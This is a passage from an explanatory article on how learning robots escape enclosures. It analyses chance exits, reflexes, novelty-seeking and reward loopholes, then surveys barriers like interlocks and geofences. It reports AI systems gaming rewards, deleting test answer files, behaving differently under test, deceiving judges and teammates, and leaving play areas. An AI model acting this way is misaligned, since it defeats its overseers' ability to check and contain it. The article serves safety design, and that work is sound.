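Chance is also a weaker explanation for the rest of the journey. If the paddock stood in a hall of 900 square metres with a front door 2 metres wider than the robot, a bouncing robot would take about 79 minutes on average to leave the hall. A robot that covered this distance quickly was probably following something, although Gaak might have been lucky, or the paddock might have been close to the access slope.

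### Walls, light and heat

A wall-following robot keeps a wall at a fixed distance on one side, so it reaches any gap within one lap. When the wall ends at a gap, the robot turns towards the missing wall, goes around the end and leaves the pen. In a square pen of 9 square metres, a lap is 12 metres and takes 40 seconds at 0.3 metres per second, so the robot takes about 20 seconds on average to reach a gap, compared with more than five minutes for a bouncing robot. The difference is just as large in the hall. If the hall is square, its walls total 120 metres and a lap takes less than seven minutes.

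Following walls doesn't always lead a robot outside. A gap much narrower than the robot's turning circle may change the side sensors' readings only briefly before the robot detects the wall on the far side and keeps following it. A robot that steers away from obstacles at a distance may even be less likely to leave than one that bounces off them, because the edges of a narrow gap trigger its sensors on both sides and it turns back.

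Light can draw a robot out even faster. If a robot has a light sensor on each side, and each sensor speeds up the wheel on the opposite side, the robot turns towards the brighter side until the two readings match, then drives straight at the light. If daylight enters the pen through the gap, the robot crosses the pen and leaves. Driving the longest straight line in the assumed pen, 4.2 metres, takes about 14 seconds. A heat-seeking robot would leave the same way if the gap opened onto a warmer space. If the light instead comes from a lamp behind a solid wall, the robot drives up to the wall and stays there.

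Magna's prey robots recharged under bright white lights, so their controllers may well have steered them towards light. If so, daylight from an open front door in June would have strongly attracted them. This would help explain Gaak's route only if Gaak was one of the prey.

Reflexes like this complicate the claim that a robot "learned to escape". If evolution produced the reflex, the robot's training contributed to its exit, even though selection never favoured getting out.

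### Exploration as a cause

So far the robots have had fixed controllers. A robot that is still learning may also leave because it is exploring.

The simplest way to explore is to choose actions at random, but a robot that does this covers distance slowly. A robot that drives at 0.3 metres per second and picks a new direction every 300 milliseconds, the length of the Khepera's control cycle, moves 9 centimetres per step, and most steps partly cancel earlier ones. Its typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so it needs about 1,100 steps, or five and a half minutes, to end up 3 metres away, compared with 10 seconds if it drove straight.

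A novelty bonus directs the robot much more strongly. In a common version, the learner receives its ordinary reward plus

β / √n

where n is the number of times it has visited the current state and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, a place that the robot has visited 100 times earns 0.1, and a doorway that it has visited once earns 1. The formula contains no term for the boundary, but the boundary is where the unvisited places begin. If the assumed pen consists of 36 squares, each half a metre across, and the robot enters one square per second, it will have visited each of them about 100 times after an hour. By then the doorway is worth ten times as much as anywhere in the pen, and the floor beyond it is worth at least as much as the doorway.

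The doorway can keep attracting the robot for a long time. Suppose the researchers end each trial when the robot leaves, put it back, and keep the visit counts. In every trial, each square in the pen gains 100 visits and the doorway gains one. After 25 trials, the bonus has fallen to 0.02 in the pen and 0.2 at the doorway, which is still ten times as large. But both bonuses keep shrinking and the ordinary reward eventually outweighs them, so exits caused by a novelty bonus should become rarer as training continues.

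The bonus also depends on which states the learner can tell apart, and these may not correspond to places. A robot with only short-range proximity sensors gets the same readings in the middle of a large pen as on an open floor outside it, so the whole outside world might count as one familiar state. With a camera, nearly every view would be new, so a robot that had one could behave quite differently at an open gate, even with the same bonus and the same pen.

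### A curious robot that could not walk

*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes the experiment closest to a curious robot in a pen. The researchers placed a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite, hit or look at. It couldn't walk and could only turn its head, hit with a leg, or crouch to bite. Its sensors registered whether a toy was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it.

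The robot learned to predict what its sensors would register after each movement. It earned reward for learning progress, which meant getting better at predicting a particular kind of situation. It earned nothing in situations it could already predict or in those where its predictions never improved. The reward did not specify what the robot should do with the toys.

In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot first mixed all its movements, then spent a period just looking around. Next it bit in every direction, whether or not there was anything to bite, and then hit out without looking at a target. Later, it bit the toy it could bite and hit the one that would swing. To see how typical this was, they built a simulation from several thousand recorded actions and ran it 200 times. The simulated robot reached a period of frequent successful biting in every run and of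 successful hitting in 78% of runs, while the complete sequence of stages appeared in 34%.

The experiment shows that a reward for learning can lead a physical robot to organised behaviour that nobody specified. It is not evidence that curiosity makes robots leave their enclosures, because this robot had no walking movement and so could not leave. If the researchers had added one, the robot would have found new things to predict at the edge of the mat and might well have spent time there.

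Oudeyer and colleagues chose learning progress to avoid a danger in a simpler design, which sends the robot wherever its predictions are worst. They warn that such a robot might discover that running fast into a wall produces an unpredictable bounce, and keep doing it. The bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, but predicting it would take perfect knowledge of the robot's body and the wall. They don't report a case of this, but in a pen with a weak fence, a robot could also break out this way without any tendency to leave.

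### When novelty holds a robot in place

A reward for novelty can also keep a learner in one place. The standard example is the "noisy TV" problem. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a learner that earns reward for new experiences in a maze containing a television that shows random pictures. The learner can never predict the next picture, so it stops in front of the screen and keeps earning reward. Counting visits doesn't necessarily help, because if each picture counts as a new state, the count is always 1 and the bonus never shrinks.

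According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem emerged soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber used prediction errors as a curiosity reward in 1991, and his first remedy was to reward only errors that shrink over time. The AIBO's reward for learning progress is a similar remedy. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains why this helps. Some uncertainty comes from a lack of experience and shrinks as experience grows, while other uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and never goes away. A reward based on the size of the error does not distinguish between the two.

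*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the thought experiment. The researchers added a television to a simulated maze, along with an action that changed the channel, and compared the learners' performance with and without the television. They concluded that randomness in the surroundings can be a real problem for this type of curiosity.

The effect may be milder than the thought experiment suggests. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared a novelty-rewarded learner with a method called SGCRL in a small simulated world with a noisy television in one room. The novelty-rewarded learner spent roughly two to four times as much of each run in that room as SGCRL did, but it didn't get trapped there. Its success rate fell by about 11%, against 8% for SGCRL.

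Whether a curious robot stays in its pen can depend on where the unpredictable activity is. A flickering lamp or a fan inside the pen might hold its attention for hours, and an observer could easily conclude that the fence was keeping it in. A moving crowd outside an open gate could draw the robot out. A curious robot that stays in its pen is therefore weak evidence that the pen is secure.

### Exits with no way back

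A robot that leaves its pen by chance seldom returns by chance if the area outside is much larger than the pen, even when the opening works equally well in both directions. The larger the area outside, the longer the robot takes to find the opening again. If the assumed pen opens into a hall of 900 square metres, a bouncing robot needs about five minutes to get out through the 0.3-metre gap and almost nine hours to get back in. In the long run it would spend 99% of its time in the hall.

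A robot can't always return after leaving its enclosure. It may have driven off a ledge it can't climb, or its battery may be flat. This matters for learning because, as Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) explain in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, methods with strong guarantees about exploration tend to assume ergodicity, which means that the learner can eventually get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states this formally as the requirement that, for every pair of states a and b, some policy starting in a has a probability above zero of visiting b.

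If ergodicity holds, a learner can safely favour the states it has visited least, because it can go back after a bad choice and loses only time. Moldovan and Abbeel object that most physical systems would break before they had explored to any reasonable extent. The novelty bonus makes this worse, since it is largest where the learner has the least experience and has never shown that it can return.

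Their remedy is to restrict exploration to policies that preserve a way back, and they tested it on problems that included exploring Martian terrain, where nobody can fetch a stuck vehicle. On Earth, a person usually can, so *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* adds an action that lets the learner ask a human to move it out of a state it can't leave on its own, which works only if someone is there to respond.

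### How to test for a learned escape

A robot can leave a pen by chance, through a reflex or by seeking novelty. An experiment could distinguish these from a learned escape with little more than a pen, a stopwatch and time.

The experimenters would first fix the controller so that it cannot change during the test, then start the robot many times from random positions. They would need many trials because the times of chance exits vary widely. When the probability of still being inside falls exponentially, the standard deviation of the exit times equals their mean. Suppose training halves the mean from 314 to 157 seconds. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need about 33 trials with a trained controller and 33 with an untrained one, or a little over four hours of driving in total.

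The untrained controller should run on the same robot at the same speed, since a faster robot gets out sooner whatever it has learned. A second comparison, with a controller trained for just as long in a closed pen, would distinguish learning to escape from learning to drive better. If both trained controllers leave equally quickly, the team has no evidence that either learned anything about exits.

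Moving the gap tests whether a robot that leaves quickly has learned a route. If it has, it should go to the old position and lose its advantage. The untrained robot also has to be tested with each new position, because position can matter even without learning, as the billiard simulations with partly regular motion showed. But moving the gap doesn't by itself change the pattern of chance exits. In *Influence of stability islands in the recurrence of particles* (2016), a hole that jumped at random among 63 positions around an oval table still produced exponential escape.

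Sealing the gap and recording where the robot goes would provide a further check. The possible explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Original gap | Moved gap | Sealed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bouncing | No quicker than an untrained robot at the same speed | Little change in a well-mixed pen | Collisions all around the pen |
| Wall-following | Out within one lap | Out within one lap | Lap after lap along the wall |
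| Light-seeking | Quick if the light comes through the gap | Slow or no exit, unless the light moves too | Robot stays at the wall nearest the light |
| A learned route | Quicker than both comparison robots | Robot goes to the old position first | Robot returns to the old position |
| Learned recognition of gaps | Quicker than both comparison robots | Still quick, often straight across the floor | No preference for the old position |

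A positive result in either of the last two rows would not explain why the robot had learned the behavior. To find out, the team would have to check the training records to see whether earlier exits had raised the score, and train new controllers with that reward removed.

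## Robots that met their reward in unintended ways

A robot can learn to leave its pen only if leaving, or something that leads to it, raises its score, and designers often misjudge what will raise a score. An unintended solution is behaviour that scores well on the stated reward but is not what the designer wanted. Physical robots have produced a few well-described examples and simulated robots many more. A simulated robot can exploit errors in the simulator as well as gaps in the reward.

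### A term that rules out spinning

The formula that Floreano and Mondada used for their Khepera in 1994 contains a guard against one such solution:

Φ = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

V rewards wheel speed in either direction, and (1 − i) rewards keeping away from walls. The middle factor guards against spinning in place by rewarding driving straight. Δv is 0 when both wheels turn the same way at the same speed and 1 when they turn at full speed in opposite directions.

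A robot spinning on the spot at full speed with nothing nearby has V = 1, Δv = 1 and i = 0. If the formula were only V × (1 − i), the robot would score 1, the maximum, without going anywhere. The middle factor, 1 − √Δv, is 0 for this robot and brings its score to 0. A robot that drives straight ahead at full speed in open space scores 1 with or without the middle factor.

In the real corridor, the shorter formula would probably have favoured spinning over driving. The best evolved robots drove at 60% of their top speed (V = 0.6), and faster robots crashed. A round robot spinning in place doesn't hit anything, so it can use its full speed (V = 1). If i is 0.2 for both, the driver scores 0.48 under the shorter formula and the spinner scores 0.8.

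The square root increases the penalty for small deviations. A Δv of 0.01 reduces the robot's score by a tenth, rather than by a hundredth as it would without the root.

Floreano and Mondada's reward did not specify a direction of travel. The Khepera is round and its wheels turn equally well both ways, so driving forwards and backwards have the same maximum score. Floreano and Keller report that the best robots all still drove with their six-sensor side in front, because those that went the other way were more likely to hit corners. This omission did no harm because the behaviour the designers would have preferred also scored better.

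In a later experiment, described in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada had a Khepera robot find a battery charger and return to it. They scored it only on speed and distance from walls, dropping the earlier term that rewarded driving straight. The robot's simulated battery ran down over 50 control cycles and recharged at a black patch in one corner, and a trial lasted up to 150 cycles. A robot that only spun would stop scoring after 50 cycles, so the battery removed much of the advantage of spinning.

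Part of the loophole remained. A robot could still have spun in the middle of the arena and driven to the charger only when its battery was low, and the formula offered no extra reward for doing anything else. Yet after 200 generations the best robots explored widely and went back with about 10% of their charge left, so a learner won't necessarily use a loophole in its reward formula. Perhaps robots that kept moving around the arena came across the charger more often in the early generations.

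### Light-seekers and a winged robot

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of surprises from researchers who evolve programs, robots and circuits. In one, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for physical robots with two wheels, two motors and two light sensors. The task was to reach a light. Watson and Ficici wanted to know whether evolution would produce the light-seeker from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*, which has crossed connections between its sensors and wheels.

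The robots reached the light, but often in unintended ways. Some backed into it, and others spun in lopsided circles that drifted towards it. A robot that turns all the time will drift if it turns more tightly on one side of each circle than on the other, so the light only needs to tighten or loosen the turn at the right moment.

Watson and Ficici found that a very large share of the possible controllers make a robot spin, while Braitenberg's design requires a delicate balance of weights, so a random search is much more likely to find spinning. Spinning robots also found the light at high motor speeds, where a robot with Braitenberg's design couldn't correct its course fast enough. They coped better with differences between individual robots and were less likely to get stuck in corners.

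The robots reached the light as the researchers wanted, and only their route was unexpected, so this is hardly an unintended solution. The route can still matter for containment. Someone who expects a robot to drive straight at a lamp might reinforce only the wall behind the lamp, but a spinning robot sweeps across a much wider strip of floor on its way.

A winged robot from Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg is a clearer case. *Creation of a Learning, Flying Robot by Means of Evolution* (Augustsson, Wolff and Nordin, 2002) was presented at a conference on evolutionary computation. The story of the robot's shortcut comes from a New Scientist article, *Winged robot learns to fly* (Sample, 2002). The robot had metre-long balsa wings covered in plastic film, with small motors to swing and twist them. It could slide up and down two vertical rods, and an elastic band held it up at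 the start of each test. A computer sent it 20 instructions per second, each of which moved the wings slightly or did nothing. A movement detector measured the lift, and the program bred new sets of instructions from those that had produced the most lift.

At first the robot only twitched. According to Sample, one of its early shortcuts for gaining height was to stand on its wing tips. That would have worked if the detector registered any upward movement, because pushing against the floor also raises the body. After three hours the robot had moved on to flapping. It turned its wings through 90 degrees, raised them edge-on, twisted them flat again and pushed down.

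*Evolving Physically Simulated Flying Creatures for Efficient Cruising* (Shim and Kim, 2006) also describes the Chalmers machine as a real robot that learned as it ran, so there is little doubt that it physically existed. Sample doesn't report how much height the robot gained on its wing tips or in how many runs it did this.

He also doesn't mention any change to the reward. The shortcut presumably disappeared because flapping began to score higher, but that can't happen when the unintended solution is the highest-scoring one available. The team could also have prevented the shortcut by mounting the robot too high for its wings to touch the floor. The robot didn't fly, and Peter Bentley, an evolutionary-computing researcher at University College London, told Sample that its motors would never be strong enough.

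### Robots that stopped signalling food

In Lausanne, Mitri, Floreano and Keller evolved robots that withheld information from each other (*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, 2009). Ten robots at a time shared an arena three metres square with a food source and a poison source. Both sources glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. A robot gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. Each robot could also flash a blue light that the others could see. At most eight robots could feed at once.

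In one version, the robots flashed blue light at random. As they got better at finding food, they crowded around it, which made that part of the arena the bluest, and the robots evolved to head for blue light. In another version, the flashing could evolve too. The blue light was most informative about the food at generation 16 and then became much less so. After generation 52, robots flashed significantly less near the food than near the poison. Over the last ten of the 500 generations, 61.5% of the robots never flashed near the food.

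The robots didn't completely stop flashing near food, and 11.2% still flashed more than half the time they were there. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weakened selection. Once the light carried little information, other robots followed it less, so a robot lost little by flashing near food. Lehman and colleagues add that in other experiments some robots kept flashing after finding food, but drove behind the food source, where the others couldn't see them.

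The score counted each robot's own feeding time, and Mitri and colleagues expected such a score to favour concealment, so the robots had not exploited a flaw in the reward. The robots evolved in a physics simulation, not as physical machines.

An earlier experiment by the Lausanne group better illustrates how a reward can produce a poor result, at least if the goal is a group that feeds well. *Evolving Robotspeak* (Zimmer, 2007) describes how unrelated robots evolved to flash when they were far from food, and others abandoned the food to follow the light. These robots ended up scoring lower than robots that had evolved without lights, even though the researchers had bred from the highest individual scorers in every generation. The researchers also loaded controllers from a version without lights onto real robots, which behaved like the simulated ones.

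### Disabling a part of the robot

Lehman and colleagues describe a case in which switching off part of a robot failed to limit what it could do. Ecarlat and colleagues were studying how a robot arm could move a small box around a table. They used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best controller it finds for each of many different outcomes, which in this study were positions of the box.

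In a follow-up experiment, the researchers disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open or close. They expected that the arm could do little more than push the box around clumsily. But the algorithm found controllers that pulled the box towards the base of the arm and then swept the gripper fast across the table. The impact forced the fingers apart and wedged the box between them. The arm could then carry the box to a broad range of positions.

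Lehman and colleagues do not say whether the arm was physical or simulated, so the case shouldn't count as evidence about hardware without further confirmation. If the arm was physical, the case would show that cutting power to a joint doesn't lock it, but in a simulator the fingers might have given way only because the simulated joint was weaker than a real one.

The same collection has two related cases that definitely took place in simulation. In 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving controllers to move a robot arm to a point in mid-air when the process suddenly began taking five times as long. A bug had disabled the arm's main motor. The controllers compensated by turning the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round a little each time.

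Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to have as many different gaits as possible in case it broke a leg. They used the MAP-Elites algorithm to search for the fastest gait for every combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows for the combination in which no foot ever touched the ground, which they had assumed was impossible.

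A restriction on a robot's parts or movements may not stop the behavior it was meant to prevent. Disabling the wheels, for example, stops a robot from driving, but if it has a heavy arm, it may still be able to shift itself by swinging the arm. This is worth checking before relying on disabled wheels to keep a robot in place.

### Circuits that used more physics than their designers

When researchers score real hardware, the search can use anything the hardware does, including effects an engineer would leave out of the design. Adrian Thompson evolved the connections on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations, the circuit did this perfectly, but only at the temperatures in his laboratory, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson disabled elements that had no connection to the main circuit,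 performance got worse. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to some subtle form of electromagnetic coupling, in which one part of a chip influences another without a wire between them.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002), by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Bird and Layzell scored the signal at the output. One successful circuit generated no signal of its own. It worked as a radio receiver, using tracks on the circuit board as an antenna to pick up signals from nearby computers and amplifying them.

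If a circuit is scored only on its output, relaying a suitable signal earns the same score as producing one. Bird and Layzell's circuit relayed a signal from nearby computers and would be useless in a room without them, while Thompson's would be unreliable in a cold room. Moving a machine to a different place, or loading its controller onto a second copy of the hardware, is therefore a good test for hidden dependence on the surroundings. Bird and Layzell's radio also shows that a closed box can confine a machine without blocking outside influences on it.

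### What changes in simulation

Much of the training behind these cases took place in simulation, mainly because real robots are slow. In the Lausanne experiment that Zimmer describes, 1,000 robots in groups of ten each ran for ten minutes per generation, for 500 generations in 20 separate populations. Running these trials back to back in a single real arena would have taken about 19 years. Simulation also protects hardware from the constant crashes of early controllers.

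Floreano and Mondada preferred a real robot to a simulation. They argued that a convincing simulation could take specialist programmers many months and cost more than building or buying the robot. They also said that simulations leave out malfunctions and wear, and that nobody can guarantee that a controller developed in simulation will transfer smoothly to a physical machine.

A simulated learner can exploit a badly chosen score just as a physical one can. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of virtual creatures together. He scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping they would develop limbs or snake-like movement. Instead, the creatures grew tall and stiff and fell over, and some did somersaults to keep moving. When a rigid tower 10 metres high topples, its centre moves about 5 metres sideways, which averages half a metre per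 second over the trial. A real tower would fall too, so the simulator was not at fault. Sims solved the problem by giving each creature time to settle before scoring began.

Correcting a reward can create a new loophole. Krcah, who built on Sims's work, wanted creatures that jumped, and scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some became tall towers that didn't move. He then scored the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some very tall creatures improved their scores nearly tenfold, still without jumping. They had a heavy head on a long pole, and kicked the foot of the pole into the air while falling head first.

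Other exploits depend on errors in the simulated physics. Sims's simulator first used the Euler method, which moves forward in short steps of time, dt, and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. In the textbook case of a weight bouncing on a spring, this multiplies the energy at every step by

1 + (ω × dt)²

where ω is 2π times the number of bounces per second. A real spring would gain nothing. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a slow bounce with ω = 1 gains about 1% in energy per second, while a fast one with ω = 10 ends the second with 2.7 times as much. Sims's swimming creatures profited from the same kind of error. By quickly twitching small parts of their bodies, they shot through the water on energy that existed only in the calculation. Some of his jumpers made two corners of their bodies collide in a way that triggered a bug and threw them into the air.

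Cheney and colleagues evolved creatures in a simulator that took longer, less precise time steps when a creature had fewer cells, because small creatures were expected to be more stable. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells, which made the time steps so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected it. The upward force that corrected this made the creatures vibrate and drift across the floor. The researchers had to set a minimum size, adjust the time steps and increase the damping on contact with the ground.

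The case closest to a containment failure in Lehman and colleagues' collection comes from a video game called NERO. Players put up walls around evolving robots so that the robots would learn to go around them. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine and let them walk straight up the walls. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots went around the walls.

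Wiggling against a wall would not have worked for a real robot. Exploits of this kind usually fail when researchers load the controller onto hardware, so they waste time more often than they cause accidents. They could still do damage, since a real motor ordered to twitch as fast as it can may overheat or strip its gears. Researchers can guard against such exploits by including realistic noise in the simulation. Meyer and colleagues describe work by Jakobi and others in which controllers evolved in simulation behaved much the same on a real Khepera, especially when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise. Lehman and colleagues also recommend looking at the simulated behaviour regularly instead of relying on the scores.

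Some programs in the collection interfered with the scoring. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scored programs by how closely their output matched text files containing the correct answers. One evolved program deleted the files. The test then had nothing to compare output against, and it gave every program a perfect score.

Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested every mutant in isolation and removed any that copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when given the test's inputs, so they passed. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, but the organisms evolved to perform the speed-increasing tasks only some of the time, so some still passed. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent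 in the normal environment.

A trained robot that behaves well in a test pen may not behave well at work if the pen looks or feels different from its workplace. This can happen even if the robot was not selected for passing the test.

### Leaving the play area for a reward

Simulated agents can learn to leave the area they were meant to stay in. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained teams of such agents to play hide-and-seek among walls, ramps and movable boxes. The hiders earned +1 for each step on which the seekers could see none of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. This reward did not require anyone to stay in the play area. OpenAI reported that without a penalty for leaving, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly. It therefore penalised agents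 that went too far outside.

The hiders' reward directly favoured running away, because it helped them stay out of sight. Gaak, by contrast, had nothing to gain outside its arena. The hiders also exploited the simulated physics to push ramps out of the play area, where the seekers couldn't use them. The seekers found that they could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

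A penalty for leaving only works if it is large enough. Suppose the seekers would find a hider if it stayed, so it gains 2 points per step by leaving, and 100 steps remain. With a one-time penalty of 50, it would still come out 150 points ahead. The designer has to know roughly how much reward an agent could gain by leaving, which is difficult before anyone has seen it try. Alternatively, the designer can build the limit into the learning algorithm as a constraint, so that the agent cannot break it in exchange for more reward.

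### Rewards for progress

Designers often add small rewards for intermediate steps, because a robot rewarded only at the goal may wander for a long time before it receives any reward. Nolfi did this with a Khepera robot that had to clear small cylinders out of a walled arena. Meyer and colleagues explain that he counted the cylinders the robot released outside the arena, but also slightly favoured controllers that picked one up. If every pick-up earned a bonus, a robot could in principle gain reward by picking up the same cylinder repeatedly.

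In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999) used the bicycle as an example in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, where they showed how to reward progress without creating such loops. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. (This Φ has nothing to do with the Khepera's score.) When the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

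γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, as before, discounts later rewards. Progress earns a bonus, and losing ground costs the learner the same bonus again.

Suppose a robot has to reach a charger and Φ is minus its distance from the charger in metres. It drives from 3 metres away to 2 metres away and back again, over and over. A naive bonus gives it +1 for each metre gained and nothing for a metre lost. With γ = 1, the two schemes compare as follows:

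| Move | Naive bonus | Bonus based on potential |
|---|---|---|
| From 3 m to 2 m | +1 | −2 − (−3) = +1 |
| From 2 m back to 3 m | 0 | −3 − (−2) = −1 |
| Whole lap | +1 | 0 |

The result holds for loops of any length, because each intermediate state's potential enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus. When γ is less than 1, the discounted bonuses over n steps add up to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

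where s₀ is the starting state and sₙ the state after n steps. In a task that goes on indefinitely, the first part shrinks towards zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. Since the learner can't change where it started, the bonus adds the same amount to every policy and leaves their ranking as it was. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, any other kind of bonus based on states and actions could change which policy is best.

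When a trial ends, the potential of the final state stays in the total reward. Suppose the charger is outside the pen and the experimenters stop the trial whenever the robot goes through the gate. If the floor just outside the gate has a high potential, the robot keeps that bonus, and the designer has accidentally rewarded it for leaving. Setting the potential of every final state to zero avoids this.

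The method preserves the best policy under the ordinary reward, even if the designer didn't want that policy. If running away is the best way to hide, it remains so after shaping, and a Khepera scored without the middle term could still earn the maximum by spinning. Shaping also doesn't correct errors in a simulator. The proof doesn't cover what the robot does before it finds the best policy, when it is most likely to drive into things.

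### Rewards written or judged by AI models

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly handed parts of reward design to AI models. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write the reward as program code, trained simulated robots with it, and gave the results back to the model to revise the code. A reward written this way can have the same gaps as one written by a person, and a designer who never had to think through each term may be less likely to notice them.

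Other projects use a model that can interpret images to score how well the robot did. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested such models on recordings of real robots and found that none did well on every task. They then trained their own model and used its scores as rewards for reinforcement learning on a physical robot. The robot learned considerably better with this model than with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model made for robotics. Rewards from humans worked better than either.

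These results measure how accurate the judges are, not how often robots learn to exploit their mistakes, but a judge that sometimes accepts failures makes such exploitation possible. In an older example with human judges, OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand in 2017 to grasp an object by asking people which of two video clips looked better. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. An AI model that sees the same view could make the same mistake, and a second camera at a different angle would be a cheap precaution.

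### How common such behaviour is

These cases can't be used to estimate how often robots find unintended solutions. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for a "greatest hits" collection. People with a good story were more likely to reply, and the editors then picked the best of those. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. The collection is still good evidence that such behaviour occurs in many kinds of system.

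Lehman and colleagues point out that papers usually report the final, successful experiment and leave out the earlier failures, so many unintended solutions are never published. They believe that digital evolution probably surprises researchers most often by selecting for something other than what they intended. They are experienced practitioners and may well be right, but their claim is about the experiments that surprised researchers, not about experiments in general. They suggest surveying researchers, but acknowledge that the results would still depend on what people chose to report.

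For physical robots the evidence is thinner still, because most of the 32 anecdotes come from simulations or other software.

Repeating an experiment shows how often a behaviour evolves, but only in that set-up. Zimmer reports that among unrelated robots selected individually, misleading signals evolved in all 20 populations. If the true rate were below 86%, this result would occur less than one time in twenty. When the robots were related and whole colonies were selected, honest signalling evolved in all 20 populations. In 12 of them the robots lit up at the food, and in the other eight they lit up at the poison to warn the others away. Whether the robots deceived or cooperated depended on the choice of reward and breeding partners, while the signal used by cooperating robots depended on chance. There are no comparable counts for the Chalmers robot or the disabled gripper.

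## Enclosures, emergency stops and legal requirements

Since designers can't reliably predict what a reward will produce, they need barriers that work whatever the controller has learned. The common ones differ in what sets them off and in how they fail:

| Barrier | What triggers it | What it does | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen or cage | Contact with the robot | Blocks it | A gap, a loose panel or an open gate |
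| Tether or overhead harness | The line going taut | Holds the robot back or catches it | The line snaps or tangles, or staff unhook it |
| Virtual wall or geofence | The robot's estimated position reaching a stored line | Stops the robot or turns it round | The estimate is wrong, or the robot is too fast to stop in time |
| Speed or force limit | A measured speed or force reaching its maximum | Holds the motors down | The measurement is wrong, or somebody raises the limit |
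| Battery or time limit | The charge or the clock running out | Ends the movement | The robot is already outside |
| Watchdog timer | An expected signal failing to arrive | Stops the robot | The signal keeps arriving while the commands are wrong |
| Emergency stop | A person pressing a button | Stops the dangerous movement | Nobody can reach the button, or its signal doesn't get through |
| Human supervision | A person noticing a problem | The person intervenes | The person is absent, distracted or too slow |

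Safety filters, which check each action the controller proposes, are a separate matter because they work inside the control software.

### Walls, gates and tethers

A solid wall needs no power, sensor or signal, so a software fault can't disable it. Its weak points are its openings and fixings. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2023) reproduces the European Union's rules for guards, the physical barriers around machinery. A fixed guard must be removable only with tools, and where possible it must not stay in place without its fixings. A panel that falls over when somebody forgets the bolts is safer than one that stays up, because people can notice the mistake before a robot pushes against the panel.

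For gates that staff use often, the rules call for an interlock, a device that sends a stop command whenever the gate is not closed. If part of the interlock is missing or broken, the machine must stop or be unable to start. The rules are meant to keep people away from moving parts, but an interlock would also have stopped Promobot IR77 as soon as the engineer opened the gate, if the company's account is true. However, an interlock stops work every time someone walks through. Staff who find this annoying may tape the switch down, so the rules also require guards that are not easy to bypass.

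A tether limits a robot's range to the length of the line, but only while it is attached. The Flyborg drifted away after technicians untethered it to get it through a door. With legged robots, researchers often use a harness that hangs from an overhead rail and catches the robot when it falls. A taut harness also carries some of the robot's weight, so a controller that learns to walk this way may depend on the support, and the robot may fall without it.

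### Limits that rely on a measurement

A geofence is a boundary stored in software. The robot estimates its position, for example from satellite signals or from how far its wheels have turned, and a program stops it at the line. Because the robot can't stop instantly, the program has to act at some distance before the boundary:

d = vt + v²/(2a) + e

Here v is the speed, t the delay before braking starts, a the deceleration and e the largest likely error in the position. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared and an error of 10 centimetres, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 0.55 metres. At 2 metres per second it needs 1.5 metres. A geofence designed for the lower speed therefore fails if the speed limit fails, even though the two look like separate protections.

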